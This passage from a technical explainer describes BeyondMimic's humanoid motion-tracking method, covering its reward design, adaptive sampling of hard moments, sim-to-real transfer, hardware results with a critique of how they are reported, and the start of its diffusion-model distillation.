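The width $\sigma_\chi$ sets how large an error has to be before it costs much. Liao and colleagues chose the widths by experiment, and the August text doesn't give their values. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use the same kind of score with widths of 0.3 metres, 0.4 radians, 1 metre per second and 3.14 radians per second. With their width for position, the score behaves as follows when every tracked body is off by the same distance:

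| Position error | Score | Gain from reducing the error by 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| 10 cm | 0.895 | 0.078 |
| 25 cm | 0.499 | 0.142 |
| 60 cm | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 100 cm | 0.000015 | 0.000029 |

Small errors barely lower the reward, so the policy gains little by correcting the last few centimetres at the expense of balance. The incentive to reduce an error is strongest at around 20 centimetres. At a metre, an improvement of 5 centimetres adds almost nothing to the reward, so the policy gets hardly any guidance on how to recover. BeyondMimic avoids wasting practice on such large errors by ending attempts that go badly wrong and starting new ones from poses in the recording.

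Keeping the scores between 0 and 1 also prevents one very large error from dominating the total reward, as it could if the reward simply subtracted the squared error. Because the scores are positive, the robot earns more by staying up. If every step brought only penalties, falling early could minimize the total penalty.

The full reward subtracts three penalties $P$, each multiplied by a fixed weight $c$:

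$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\left(c_1P_{\text{angle}}+c_2P_{\text{jerk}}+c_3P_{\text{collision}}\right).$$

The first penalty discourages joint angles close to the mechanical stops. In mujocolab's mjlab library, such a penalty is zero while all joints stay within a "soft" limit, according to the documentation.

The second penalty discourages jerky commands. The usual version adds up the squared differences between the current and previous outputs. If one output jumps from 0 to 1 in one step, the sum is 1. If it rises by 0.1 in each of ten steps, the sum is 0.1. In the example joint, both changes add the same 12.5 newton-metres of torque.

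The third penalty counts the bodies that press against another part of the robot with more than a set force. It exempts the end-effectors (the hands and feet), so the robot can clap without being penalized.

Liao and colleagues also allow two optional terms for the anchor's position and orientation in the room, which reward the robot for returning to the recorded path. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its version of the task. *motion tracking*, a guide to Unitree's training code, gives each a weight of 0.5.

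### One reward for a balance and a cartwheel

In BeyondMimic, posture and timing come from the recording, so the reward doesn't need hand-written bonuses for an upright torso or regular steps. The first would penalise a cartwheel, and the second would penalise standing on one leg. The same velocity formula, with the same weight, rewards stillness during a balance, when the target velocities are close to zero, and speed during a cartwheel.

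The reward shared by all movements comes from DeepMimic. BeyondMimic also uses the same joint settings for every movement, because stiffness and action scale depend on the motor's inertia and strength, which don't change from one movement to the next.

Shared widths are still a compromise. With the widths above, a wobble of 0.1 metres per second during a balance lowers the velocity score by only 1%, although it may be the start of a fall. The policy learns precision from the total reward over time. A robot that tracks perfectly earns 4 points per step, and with $\gamma=0.99$ its discounted future rewards add up to about 400 points at most, which it loses if it falls. Training therefore favours correcting a dangerous wobble, even when the wobble itself barely lowers the score.

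Using few penalties helps for a similar reason. An energy penalty that suits a slow walk might discourage the explosive push needed for a jump, so the researchers would have to adjust its weight for each movement. Liao and colleagues kept only the three penalties they considered critical for the real robot. They didn't remove the penalties one at a time or vary the joint stiffness, so their results show that the combination works but not that each part is necessary.

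### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends almost entirely on how the robot moves, not on the forces involved. A robot that lands hard or wastes energy can get the same reward as one that doesn't, provided their bodies move in nearly the same way. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman add penalties for sliding feet and for foot forces above 300 newtons. The mjlab library also has ready-made penalties for motor torque and electrical power, but BeyondMimic doesn't use them.

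Because the position score averages errors over 14 tracked bodies, it can hide a large error in one of them. If one hand is 30 centimetres off and everything else is perfect, the score falls only to 0.93, the same as if every body were off by 8 centimetres. A hand that far off may hardly matter in a dance, but it would miss a door handle the robot was trying to grasp. The reward also has no term for a movement's purpose, so a robot copying a football kick earns the same whether or not it hits a ball.

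Every departure from the recording lowers the reward, so a policy trained with pushes learns to resist them rather than give way. *SoftMimic* (2025) changes the objective so that a force moves the robot away from the recording by an amount that depends on a stiffness the user chooses.

A good tracking score doesn't guarantee strength either. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained two policies with identical rewards, but applied random forces to the robot's hands while training one of them. The two tracked about equally well in simulation without outside forces. On the real G1, a 4-kilogram weight on the hand moved the elbow by 15.5 degrees under the ordinary policy and by 6.6 degrees under the one trained with forces. The robot also held 6 kilograms under the second policy.

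## Training on the hard moments and moving from simulation to the robot

A tracking policy trains in short attempts called *episodes*. In each episode, the simulator places the robot at some moment of the recording, and the policy tries to follow the motion from there. A three-minute dance may contain only a few difficult seconds, so how much useful practice the policy gets depends on where the episodes start.

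### When an attempt ends and where the next one starts

In the August 2025 version by Liao and colleagues, the simulator ends an episode early if the anchor's height or tilt is too far from the recording, or if any hand or foot is much too high or too low, because the robot has then probably fallen or lost the motion. The second check catches a robot that stays upright but skips the movement. If it keeps both feet on the floor during a high kick, its torso may pass the first check, but the kicking foot is a metre too low. Horizontal drift and a wrong heading never end an episode.

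When a training episode stops early, the robot loses the future reward, and the policy avoids practising where its errors are too large for the reward to guide learning.

The simulator starts the next episode with the robot in the recorded pose and at the recorded velocities for the new starting moment, with small random changes to both. The robot can therefore begin in mid-air and practise landing a jump before it has learned to take off. The random changes prepare it for the slightly wrong poses it will get into by itself.

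### Adaptive sampling

Earlier systems, including ASAP and PHC, commonly gave every moment of the recording an equal chance of being the starting point. A two-second cartwheel in a 180-second recording then gets about 1% of the starts. Episodes that begin earlier reach the cartwheel only if the robot doesn't fail first, so most of the practice goes to movements the policy can already do.

BeyondMimic uses *adaptive sampling* instead, which starts more episodes where the robot tends to fail:

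1. The procedure divides the recording into $B$ bins of one second each.
2. For each bin $s$, it counts episodes, $N_s$, and failures, $F_s$, and keeps a running average of the failure rate:
$$\bar f_s \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\bar f_s+\eta\,\frac{F_s}{N_s}.$$
A small $\eta$ stops a few unlucky falls from changing the sampling abruptly.
3. It gives each bin a weight that includes failures in the bins just after it:
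$$w_s=\sum_{u=0}^{K-1}\beta^{u}\,\bar f_{s+u}.$$
The decay $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes later failures count for less, and $K$ is the number of bins in the sum. Bins past the end of the recording count as zero.
4. It turns the weights into probabilities and mixes in a share $\lambda$ of uniform sampling:
$$p_s=\frac{\lambda}{B}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{w_s}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}w_j}.$$

Step 3 includes a look-ahead because a fall usually begins with an earlier mistake. A robot that lands a spin badly may have pushed off badly a second before, in which case it needs to practise the push-off. The August text describes $F_s$ as the failures "starting in" a bin, which could mean that a failure counts towards the bin where the episode began. The look-ahead makes more sense if a failure counts towards the bin where the robot fell, as in the example below.

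The uniform share in step 4 keeps the easy parts in training. Without it, the policy could lose skills it no longer trained on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a recording lasts four seconds and the robot fails 60% of the time in the third second and never elsewhere. With $\beta=0.5$, $K=3$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the calculation gives:

| Second | Failure rate | Weight | Share of total weight | Probability of starting here |
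|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The hard second gets about twice as many starts as it would under uniform sampling, which gives each second a probability of 0.25. The difference is far greater in a long recording. If the same hard second came in the middle of a 180-second recording and nothing else went wrong, about 51% of episodes would start in it, compared with 0.6% under uniform sampling. Another 39% would start in the two seconds before it.

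Only relative failure rates determine where practice goes. Once the policy has improved on the hard second, practice shifts to the parts where it now fails more often. If it fails nowhere else, that second keeps its 51% share of practice even when the robot falls there only one time in a hundred.

### What adaptive sampling changed

To measure the benefit of adaptive sampling, Liao and colleagues trained policies for five motions with and without it. They counted the training iterations until the policy could complete the whole motion in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training. An iteration is one round of collecting practice and updating the network. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's training, each of 8,192 simulated robots got about half a second of practice per iteration, and 20,000 iterations took about 25 hours on one graphics card.

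| Motion | Without adaptive sampling | With adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo's celebration (short) | 3,000 iterations | 1,500 iterations |
| Swallow balance (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| Long dance with a cartwheel | Failed at the cartwheel | 8,000 |
| Long dance with a jumping spin | Failed at the spin | 9,000 |
| Long fighting and sports recording | Failed at a balance | 10,000 |

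The policies that failed had trained for 30,000 iterations, at least three times as long as the successful ones needed. The short clips gained less, as one would expect, because uniform sampling already reaches their hard parts fairly often.

The difference for long recordings is too large to dismiss, but the test covers only five motions with a single figure for each, and reinforcement learning results can vary between training runs. Liao and colleagues also switched the whole procedure on or off, so their test doesn't measure how much the extra weight before a failure or the uniform share contributes. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's study doesn't measure this either, because every policy in it was trained more often on poorly tracked moments.

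### Getting the simulation right

Running a policy in MuJoCo is also an easy first check before it goes onto a robot. The two simulators calculate contact differently, so a policy that depends on a quirk of one will often fail in the other. In the August tests, the policies completed every long recording in MuJoCo.

Liao and colleagues attribute their success on the physical robot mainly to careful modelling and engineering, with only a little randomization. For example, their simulation includes the inertia of each motor's rotor, which the gearbox magnifies. If a wrist joint's rotor has an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² after gearing and the hand adds 0.005, a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates the joint at 67 radians per second squared. Without the rotor, the simulated acceleration would be 200, so the policy would be trained on a wrist that responds three times as strongly to the same torque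 as the real one.

For the November 2025 revision, Liao and colleagues took the robot's physical parameters from the manufacturer, according to a summary by the research index Frontier. They did no *system identification*, in which engineers measure a particular robot's behaviour and adjust the simulation to match it. ASAP, by contrast, needed data from the real robot to train its correction model.

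### Three randomized properties and pushes

Some differences between the simulation and the robot will always remain. To prepare the policy for them, Liao and colleagues randomize three properties during training:

- **The friction of the ground**, since floors differ.
- **The default joint angles**, which stand in for calibration errors. If an encoder's zero point is off by one degree, the robot misreads the joint's angle and also moves the joint to a setpoint that is one degree off. The simulator shifts both together.
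- **The torso's centre of mass**, which depends on things such as the exact position of the battery and cables.

BeyondMimic also disturbs the robot during training so that it learns to recover. The August text doesn't give the ranges of these disturbances, but Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used a similar set for their own G1 policies. They varied the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2 and moved the torso's centre of mass by up to 2.5 centimetres forwards or backwards and 5 centimetres in the other directions. They pushed the robot every one to three seconds, changing its velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis. They also added random errors to the sensor readings.

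Too much randomization can make the robot's motion worse. A policy without a history can hardly tell whether the floor is slippery until a foot slides, so it has to move in a way that works on every floor it might encounter. A wider range of floors makes it move more cautiously, and a cautious take-off may be too weak for a spin. Liao and colleagues say that excessive randomization harmed motion quality in earlier systems, but they didn't test this by adding or removing randomized properties in their own system.

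Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's results independently support using a short list of randomizations. Their main policy moved from simulation to a real G1 without further training and kept the robot balanced while people pushed and dragged it. The robot could also crouch on a soft mattress, although its training included no soft ground. But their motions were less acrobatic than BeyondMimic's, so the results are weak evidence of how much randomization a cartwheel needs.

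### Estimating position and speed on the robot

The robot's position and speed are known exactly in simulation, but the real robot has to estimate them. For motion tracking, Liao and colleagues do this without outside cameras. Software on the robot combines two standard tools to update the estimate 500 times a second.

A *momentum observer* compares how the robot's momentum changes with how the motors and gravity should change it. The difference comes from contact with the outside world, so it shows when a foot is carrying weight. A *Kalman filter* combines predictions with sensor measurements and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

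Contact matters because a planted foot provides a fixed point. If the joint speeds show that the pelvis is moving forward at 0.5 metres per second relative to a foot that is standing still, the pelvis must also be moving through the room at that speed. If the foot is sliding backwards at 0.1 metres per second, the true speed is only 0.4. Over ten seconds, that error would put the estimated position off by a metre, and the policy would correct for a drift that hadn't happened.

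Getting up from the floor causes similar trouble, because the robot may be supporting itself on its knees, forearms or back. For such motions, the team either corrected the estimated position with LiDAR or removed the inputs that depend on it. Drift still caused occasional failures with both the combined model and the tracking policies.

The robot must also compute its commands quickly. The tracking network runs on the robot's ordinary processor and produces a command in less than a millisecond. During a sprint, a foot moving at 5 metres per second travels less than 5 millimetres in that time. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, it would travel 10 centimetres, and the command would suit a pose the robot had already left.

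### What "a single setup" means

Liao and colleagues describe BeyondMimic's tracking stage as a single setup that uses the same settings for every motion, but each motion still gets its own network. In the code released by HybridRobotics, each training run takes the name of one motion and produces one policy.

Adding a new recording therefore takes computing time but little human work. At the training speed that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman report, 10,000 iterations would take roughly half a day.

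Getting up and similar movements are a small exception, since someone still has to decide how the robot will estimate its position.

The number of policies depends on the version:

- **August 2025:** The text by Liao and colleagues gives 25 long recordings and four short clips, which makes 29 policies with one for each. Its list of tested motions includes a few more long recordings, so the true number may be slightly higher. The project page for BeyondMimic shows clips on the real robot from policies trained on 14 of the long recordings.
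- **November 2025:** Frontier's summary of the revision by Liao and colleagues gives 30 clips on the real robot, but no number of policies.
- **August 2026:** For the journal paper, Frontier gives no separate figures and relies on the preprint's.

### Released code and who uses it

The team released its tracking code in two parts. One trains policies in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's simulation software, and HybridRobotics says it should work for any LAFAN1 motion suitable for a real robot "without tuning any parameters". The other, HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Inference*, runs trained policies in the MuJoCo simulator or on a G1 robot. Neither part covers the second-stage diffusion model.

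The software that runs the policy keeps the network, the reference motion, the order of the joints and their stiffness in a single file. This prevents the training code and the robot from numbering the joints differently, a simple but dangerous mistake that could send a command for the knee to the elbow. An operator starts the policy with Unitree's remote control, and an emergency button switches the joints to damping. HybridRobotics warns that running the policies on real robots is dangerous and entirely at the user's own risk.

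Other developers have built on both parts. NVIDIA credits BeyondMimic's training software for some of the code in SONIC, its humanoid control project. NVIDIA's *G1 Whole-Body Tracker* uses BeyondMimic's anchored tracking reward and its rules for stiffness, damping and action scale. ioai-tech's *humanoid_controller* packages the BeyondMimic controller with walking controllers from other groups.

Researchers also use the recipe to test other methods. Araújo and colleagues used it to compare ways of retargeting motion, and *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses BeyondMimic policies for a similar comparison. Such work shows that people outside the original team can train policies with the recipe, but it usually holds the recipe constant, so it can't show which parts matter.

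### Which choices matter

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman provide the most direct evidence. They changed one design choice at a time in a policy trained on 11,151 motions. Removing the history of measurements hurt tracking accuracy more than any other change, but doubling it from 10 to 20 time steps brought no consistent improvement.

They also tested which pose the policy's output should adjust. In BeyondMimic, an output of zero sends each joint towards a fixed default pose. Their main policy instead adjusts the joint angles in the current frame of the recording, so an output of zero already gives roughly the right pose. Switching to BeyondMimic's version raised errors in the position and orientation of the tracked bodies by 5 to 6% but lowered the pelvis's orientation error by 5%, so the choice seems to matter little.

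A more elaborate method, *teacher-student training*, didn't help much either. In this method, a first policy learns with information only the simulator has, and a second policy then learns partly by staying close to the first. This reduced some errors by up to 8% but raised the pelvis's orientation error by 8%, and it required training two policies. BeyondMimic's simpler approach of training the final tracking policy directly therefore seems reasonable.

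Amadio and Mingo Hoffman repeated these comparisons with a second random seed and saw consistent trends. But the robot didn't fall in the simulated tests with any of the versions, so the study compares the accuracy of policies that already work and can't show which choices determine whether a robot lands a flip.

Choosing the right training motions may matter as much as designing the policy. *LIMMT* reports that three different controllers, including BeyondMimic, did better with a carefully selected 3% of the AMASS motion collection than with all of it. BeyondMimic's adaptive sampling changes how often the policy practises each second of a recording, but it doesn't distinguish difficult movements from faulty ones. If a badly converted second makes the robot fall every time, the sampling will keep selecting it.

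## How well the robot reproduces human motion

BeyondMimic's tracking policies completed every test recording in simulation. The physical robot has performed mostly excerpts, and accounts differ on how many.

### From the simulator to the test field

Liao and colleagues drew the 25 long recordings for the August 2025 tests at random from Unitree's 40, so the perfect result in simulation is also evidence about the 15 they left out. If the method could not reproduce three of the 40, a random draw of 25 would miss all three less than 5% of the time.

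The team chose the material for the physical robot by hand. Their test field was too small for whole recordings in which the performer covers a lot of ground, so they picked 29 demanding clips with fast movement or frequent contact. Four are the short clips from earlier systems, and the other 25 are excerpts from the long recordings. The start and end times in the August text give this breakdown:

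| Type of recording | Clips on the robot | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8 | About 3 minutes |
| Dancing | 5 | About 7 minutes, plus the end of one recording |
| Falling and getting up | 4 | 73 seconds |
| Running | 3 | 98 seconds |
| Jumping | 3 | 49 seconds |
| Fighting and sports | 2 | 9 seconds, plus the end of one recording |
| Short clips from earlier systems | 4 | Each performed whole |

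The robot performed about 15 minutes of clips, a fifth of what ran in simulation. Dancing makes up about half of that time, including one recording of roughly three minutes performed from beginning to end. The excerpts from the jumping recordings total less than a minute.

Press accounts of the journal paper differ on how many motions the physical robot performed. 网易 reports that all of the roughly two and a half hours of motion ran in simulation and that 21 representative clips, about 15 minutes in total, ran on the robot. 商傳媒 gives the number as 30 representative movements.

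These figures may not conflict, since 21 clips could easily contain 30 distinct movements. The total length also matches the August list, so the journal paper may be regrouping many of the same performances. The two sets can't be identical, because the aerial cartwheels and spin-kicks didn't appear until November. 网易 also writes that the robot can learn hundreds of movements and transfer these skills to hardware, but it counts only the 21 clips on the real G1.

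### Kicks, balances, cartwheels and the Charleston

Liao and colleagues sort the August clips into four groups. One contains short, fast movements that other teams had already shown on a robot, such as the side kick from KungfuBot and Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration, a jump with a turn in the air, from ASAP. They say the earlier teams had shown each movement only once at a time. Their own robot repeated such movements five times in a row with no visible loss of stability. An operator restarted the policy by hand each time, so every attempt had to begin from roughly where the last one had ended.

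BeyondMimic's robot could also complete slow balancing movements, though it sometimes had to catch itself. It stood on one leg and held the "swallow" pose from HuB, another one-legged balance. These movements require precision because an error of one degree in the ankle of an upright G1 moves its centre of mass about a centimetre, which matters a good deal above one narrow foot.

The third group contains the most athletic movements: hops on one leg and on both, two cartwheels in a row, a sprint out and back, and forward jumps with a half or full turn. Liao and colleagues knew of nobody who had published these on a humanoid before, except possibly Boston Dynamics with its Atlas robot. All of them come from three-minute recordings, so the policy that performs the full turn also has to reproduce the movements before and after it.

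The last group tests style. The robot danced the Charleston, moonwalked, shuffled like an elderly person, dropped from a walk into a crawl, and made badminton and tennis strokes. Liao and colleagues write that casual observers recognise these movements instantly, but in the August version this is their own impression rather than a measured result.

For the journal paper, the team also tested the robot outdoors on soft soil, fallen leaves and uneven ground. NetEase (网易) reports that the training had included no such surfaces, yet the robot performed aerial cartwheels, several ordinary cartwheels in a row, crawling, a jump up from the ground and martial arts moves. The tracking policy takes no camera images, so it can only react to a dip in the ground once a foot lands late or the body starts to tilt.

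A common complaint about humanoid videos is that they show choreographed routines, and *From Puppets to Partners* (Li, Wang and Luo, 2025) notes that this is often true. BeyondMimic's outdoor trials partly address the complaint. Each tracking policy still follows one recording frame by frame, but the robot also completed a cartwheel on leaves and soft soil, which were not part of the recording, so the motion doesn't depend on a perfectly flat laboratory floor.

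*A Kung Fu Athlete Bot That Can Do It All Day* (2026) argues that the movements used in work with LAFAN1, including BeyondMimic, are not demanding enough to reach the hardware's performance limits. Its team had a reason to find fault with the older data, because it had built a new collection from training videos of national-level martial artists. The criticism is fair for much of the August list, which includes three minutes of walking, but less so for the aerial cartwheel.

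### How fast the aerial cartwheel turns

An aerial cartwheel is a cartwheel without hands. The robot has nothing to push against in the air, so its legs have to throw the body up and start it turning before the last foot leaves the ground. According to 网易, the G1's acceleration peaked at 31 metres per second squared, about 3.2 times the acceleration of gravity. Its pelvis turned at an average of 7.01 radians per second and a peak of 15.7 (about two and a half turns per second). The robot landed under control and needed almost no extra movement to recover.

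The team compared the robot's average rotation speed with the average of about 7.75 radians per second reported for skilled human performers in aerial movements. The robot reached 90% of that speed. Its peak of 15.7 radians per second is twice the human average, but comparing the two would be meaningless because a person's rotation speed also peaks well above its average.

Even the comparison of averages mostly tests how well the policy tracks the recorded motion. The reward compares each body's rotation speed with the recorded one, and the recording keeps the performer's timing unless someone slows it down, so a policy that follows a human cartwheel closely will turn about as fast as a human. The most informative comparison would be with the performer in that recording. Still, the measurement shows that the G1's motors are strong enough to rotate the robot at close to human speed, which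 the retargeted file alone could not establish.

Body size complicates the matter further. IEEE RAS puts the G1 at about 1.3 metres and a typical human demonstrator at perhaps 1.8. Suppose both jump to the same height relative to their bodies. Time in the air grows with the square root of jump height, so the robot gets only 85% of the person's flight time:

$$\frac{T_{\text{robot}}}{T_{\text{human}}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.3}{1.8}}\approx 0.85.$$

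To complete the same rotation in that time, it would have to turn 18% faster, at about 9.1 radians per second instead of 7.75. By this standard, the robot's speed of 7.01 radians per second is only 77% of the human level.

If the robot keeps the performer's timing instead, it doesn't need to turn faster than the person, but it has to jump higher relative to its height. To stay in the air for half a second, any body must raise its centre of mass by about 31 centimetres (assuming it takes off and lands at the same height). That is 17% of the person's height and 24% of the robot's. For its size, the robot then needs less spin but a higher jump, so you can't tell from rotation speed alone which is more agile. "Human-level agility" reasonably describes how quickly the G1 turned in this movement, but not its athletic ability in general.

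### Does it look human?

Rotation speed has little to do with whether a movement looks natural, so the team ran a user study for the journal paper. The 77 participants watched the robot walk and run under BeyondMimic and under the G1's standard built-in controller from Unitree. 商傳媒 reports that they judged BeyondMimic's movement more human-like in 70.8% of the comparisons. The figure would have been about 50% if they had seen no difference.

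The 70.8% is a share of comparisons, not of participants. No whole number out of 77 gives that figure, so each participant presumably judged several pairs. Answers from one person tend to be similar, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of answers from different people. But even if each participant counted as only one independent answer, the margin of error would extend from about 61% to 81%, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to who happened to take part.

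The choice of clips could also skew the results by chance, and adding participants wouldn't fix that. If everyone sees the same few seconds of walking, a stiff turn or an awkward first step in one clip affects every answer. Speed and camera angle can also affect the answers, since a faster walk or a closer view can look livelier regardless of the software controlling the robot.

Unitree's controller is a sensible baseline because it runs on the same robot, so differences in appearance can't sway viewers, and because it is what buyers of the G1 get. But a manufacturer's walking controller has to keep customers' robots upright, and looking human is at best a secondary aim. BeyondMimic's overall win is therefore unsurprising, and the 29.2% of comparisons it lost may be more notable.

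Beating Unitree's controller could simply mean that imitation produces more human-looking movement than hand-written goals do, which DeepMimic had already shown for simulated characters. A comparison with other systems that learn from human recordings, such as TWIST or GMT, would be a harder test of whether BeyondMimic's particular design makes movement more natural.

The study also ranks two robots against each other but doesn't measure how close either comes to human motion. To test this, the researchers could have shown the robot's movement and the original performer's on the same plain digital figure, then asked viewers which was the person. If viewers were right only half the time, as they would be by guessing, the robot's movement would have passed for human.

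Walking and running are a narrow test for a method promoted for its dances and cartwheels. They suit a comparison because both controllers can do them and most people readily notice an odd walk. But the result doesn't carry over to the Charleston or the tennis strokes. A dance contains many more poses that can go slightly wrong, and viewers who don't know the steps may not notice the errors.

### How often the robot succeeds

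Liao and colleagues give no success rates for the physical robot in the August text. They mention occasional failures from drift in the position estimate, but not how many attempts each clip took or how often the robot fell.

The five repetitions in a row are the closest thing to a hardware success rate, but they are weak evidence of reliability. A policy that succeeds only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing five in a row. Establishing a success rate above 95% at the usual confidence level would require 59 attempts without a failure. That would take an afternoon for a side kick, and for an aerial cartwheel it could also damage some of the robot's gearboxes.

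The team looked for difficult clips, which makes the August list more impressive than a random sample of the recordings, many of which would be gentle. But the team also decided which performances to show, and readers can't tell from a list of completed clips what the team tried and dropped. It would be fairer to choose the clips beforehand and report every attempt, including falls.

The August text also has no figures for how closely the robot followed the recordings on hardware. Joint angles would have been easy to compare because the robot's encoders already log them, though measuring body positions would need outside cameras. Liao and colleagues describe the hardware results as having "state-of-the-art motion quality", but without either measurement, that description rests on visual judgement.

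Selective reporting is less of a problem in later work for tests in simulation, where it is easy to run many attempts. *SuperMimic* reports results on 129,514 motions, both ordinary and spectacular, with 179 failures for NVIDIA's SONIC and none for its own best policy. For the real G1, *SuperMimic* too presents a video.

One unedited film of a success is enough to show that a G1 is physically capable of an aerial cartwheel, and that a policy trained purely in simulation can make it perform one. It is also enough to support a claim to have done something first. "Robustly" and "reliably" are claims about frequency, so they need a count of attempts.

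Viewers also tend to infer too much about the robot's other abilities. Scientific American makes this point about a humanoid that ran a half-marathon. We would infer something about a human runner's balance, perception and resilience from their finish, but the robot's finish doesn't support the same inference. The roboticist Rodney Brooks adds in the article that running safely in the crowd would have been amazing, and that robots are nowhere near it. Similarly, a person who can land an aerial cartwheel can also hop over a puddle, but a BeyondMimic tracking policy trained on a recording of the cartwheel will hop only if the recording contains a hop, and only at the moment when the performer did.

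## Combining many skills in one diffusion model

A program that stored all of BeyondMimic's tracking policies and switched between them on request would have trouble at the switches, because each policy is trained only from states close to its own recording. Suppose the robot is jogging and the user wants a cartwheel. If the recorded performer approached the cartwheel slowly with the left foot in front, but the robot arrives at speed on its right foot, the cartwheel policy's training may not have included any similar state.

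The program would have to wait for a moment in the jog that closely resembles a moment in the cartwheel recording. The 29 policies form 812 ordered pairs to check, and some pairs may have no such moment. The program would also have to work out which skill serves the user's goal, and a tracking policy can't help with this because its inputs don't include a goal.

Another option is to have a separate planning model generate a new movement that leads from the jog into the cartwheel, and have a tracking policy follow it. Liao and colleagues point out that the planner may generate movements the robot can't follow because they are unlike any the tracking policy has practised. If the planner rarely updates its plan, the robot can't react to changes around it, but if the plan changes constantly, the robot may never carry any version out. BeyondMimic avoids splitting planning from tracking by training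 one model to generate the movement and the motor commands together.

### Turning policies into training data

The human recordings contain no motor commands, so BeyondMimic gets them from the tracking policies. It runs each policy in simulation and records the robot's state and the policy's command at every time step. In the distillation step, it trains one diffusion model on all the simulation data.

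A well-known weakness of this kind of copying, called *behaviour cloning*, is that the model's commands are always slightly off, so the robot drifts into states that the recordings don't cover, where the commands get even worse. *PDP* (2024), a method for simulated characters, says this is why simply training a diffusion model on expert commands doesn't work for them, especially when they walk on two legs.

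A rough calculation shows how little room for error there is. A standing robot that makes no corrections falls like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and starts a distance $x_0$ away from the balance point, that distance grows as

$$x(t)=x_0\cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. With $h=0.7$ metres, an offset of 1 centimetre becomes 21 centimetres after one second.

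*PDP* addresses this problem by recording an expert policy as it recovers from mistakes. The simulator adds random noise to each command before executing it, but the recording keeps the original command. Suppose the policy outputs 0.5 for a joint, the noise changes this to 0.7, and the robot starts to lean. The recording pairs the first state with 0.5 and the leaning state with the policy's correction. The model therefore trains on many mistakes and their corrections without learning to make the mistakes.

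Liao and colleagues collected their data in a similar way and added domain randomization. A diffusion model takes much longer than a tracking policy to compute a command, so they trained the tracking policies with random delays between command and movement. The recorded commands therefore already allow for a late response.

### How a diffusion model generates a movement

Training starts from a short piece of the recorded data, called a *trajectory* and written $\tau^0$. It is a list of numbers giving the robot's states and commands over the next few steps. The software mixes it with random noise:

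$$\tau^k=\sqrt{m_k}\,\tau^0+\sqrt{1-m_k}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and $k$ is the noise level. At $k=0$ the trajectory is clean and $m_k$ is 1. As $k$ rises, $m_k$ falls towards 0, until the trajectory is almost all noise.

The network receives the noisy trajectory, the noise level and a record $O$ of what the robot has just done. It has to estimate the clean trajectory. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error between its estimate and the original:

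$$\mathcal{L}=\left\|\hat\tau^0(\tau^k,O,k)-\tau^0\right\|^2.$$

To see why the noise is useful, suppose that at some point the person steps 1 metre to the left (−1) in half of the recordings and 1 metre to the right (+1) in the other half. A network without the noisy trajectory as input must make the same prediction for both. Predicting +1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2, while predicting 0 always gives an error of 1. Training therefore favours 0, a step straight ahead that is in none of the recordings and would make the robot walk into a pillar if one were in the way.

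A diffusion model also gives the average at first, but it doesn't stop there. For this example, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error has an exact formula, $\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{m_k}\,\tau^k/(1-m_k)\big)$. Suppose the noisy value is 0.5:

| Noise | $\sqrt{m_k}$ | Best estimate of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Light | 0.9 | 0.98 |

A value of 0.5 almost certainly came from a step to the right if the noise is light. Heavy noise hides nearly all information about the step's direction, so the best estimate is then close to the average.

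To generate a new movement, the software starts with pure noise and cleans it up in repeated small steps. The network estimates the clean trajectory, and the software works out how much of the current trajectory must be noise, $\hat\epsilon$. It then removes only part of that noise and adds a little fresh noise:

$$\tau^{k-1}=c_k\left(\tau^k-g_k\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_k z\right).$$

The numbers $c_k$, $g_k$ and $\sigma_k$ come from a fixed schedule, and $z$ is a new list of random numbers. In the example, the random start lies slightly to one side. The next estimate lies a little further that way, and after enough rounds the value settles near −1 or +1. Another random start may lead to the other side, but hardly any end up in the middle.

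Human recordings are full of such choices. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research argue that diffusion models are well suited to imitating people because people act differently in the same situation, and simpler models can distort this variety. They add that the parts of an action depend on each other. For example, a robot trips if its left leg follows the step to the left while its right leg follows the one to the right. A diffusion model generates the commands for all the joints together, so it can learn which ones belong together.

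### Why the model predicts states as well as commands

Several earlier diffusion models generated only motor commands. DiffuseLoco combined many gaits of a four-legged robot in one such model and ran it on real hardware. PDP followed text prompts and recovered from pushes in more than one way. But Liao and colleagues note that users can't easily direct these models towards a new goal without retraining.

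Commands are hard to check against a goal because the two describe different things. The goal "move at 1 metre per second" describes the robot's body. If a predicted state has the pelvis moving at 0.7 metres per second, a program can subtract to find that the robot is 0.3 metres per second too slow. A command such as "set the knee to 11 degrees past straight" contains no speed. Because BeyondMimic's joints are soft, the command's effect also depends on the robot's pose, its weight and which foot is on the ground. Calculating the speed that results from the commands would take a physics simulation.

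BeyondMimic therefore generates future states and commands as one trajectory:

$$\tau=[a_t,\,s_{t+1},\,a_{t+1},\dots,\,s_{t+H},\,a_{t+H}],$$

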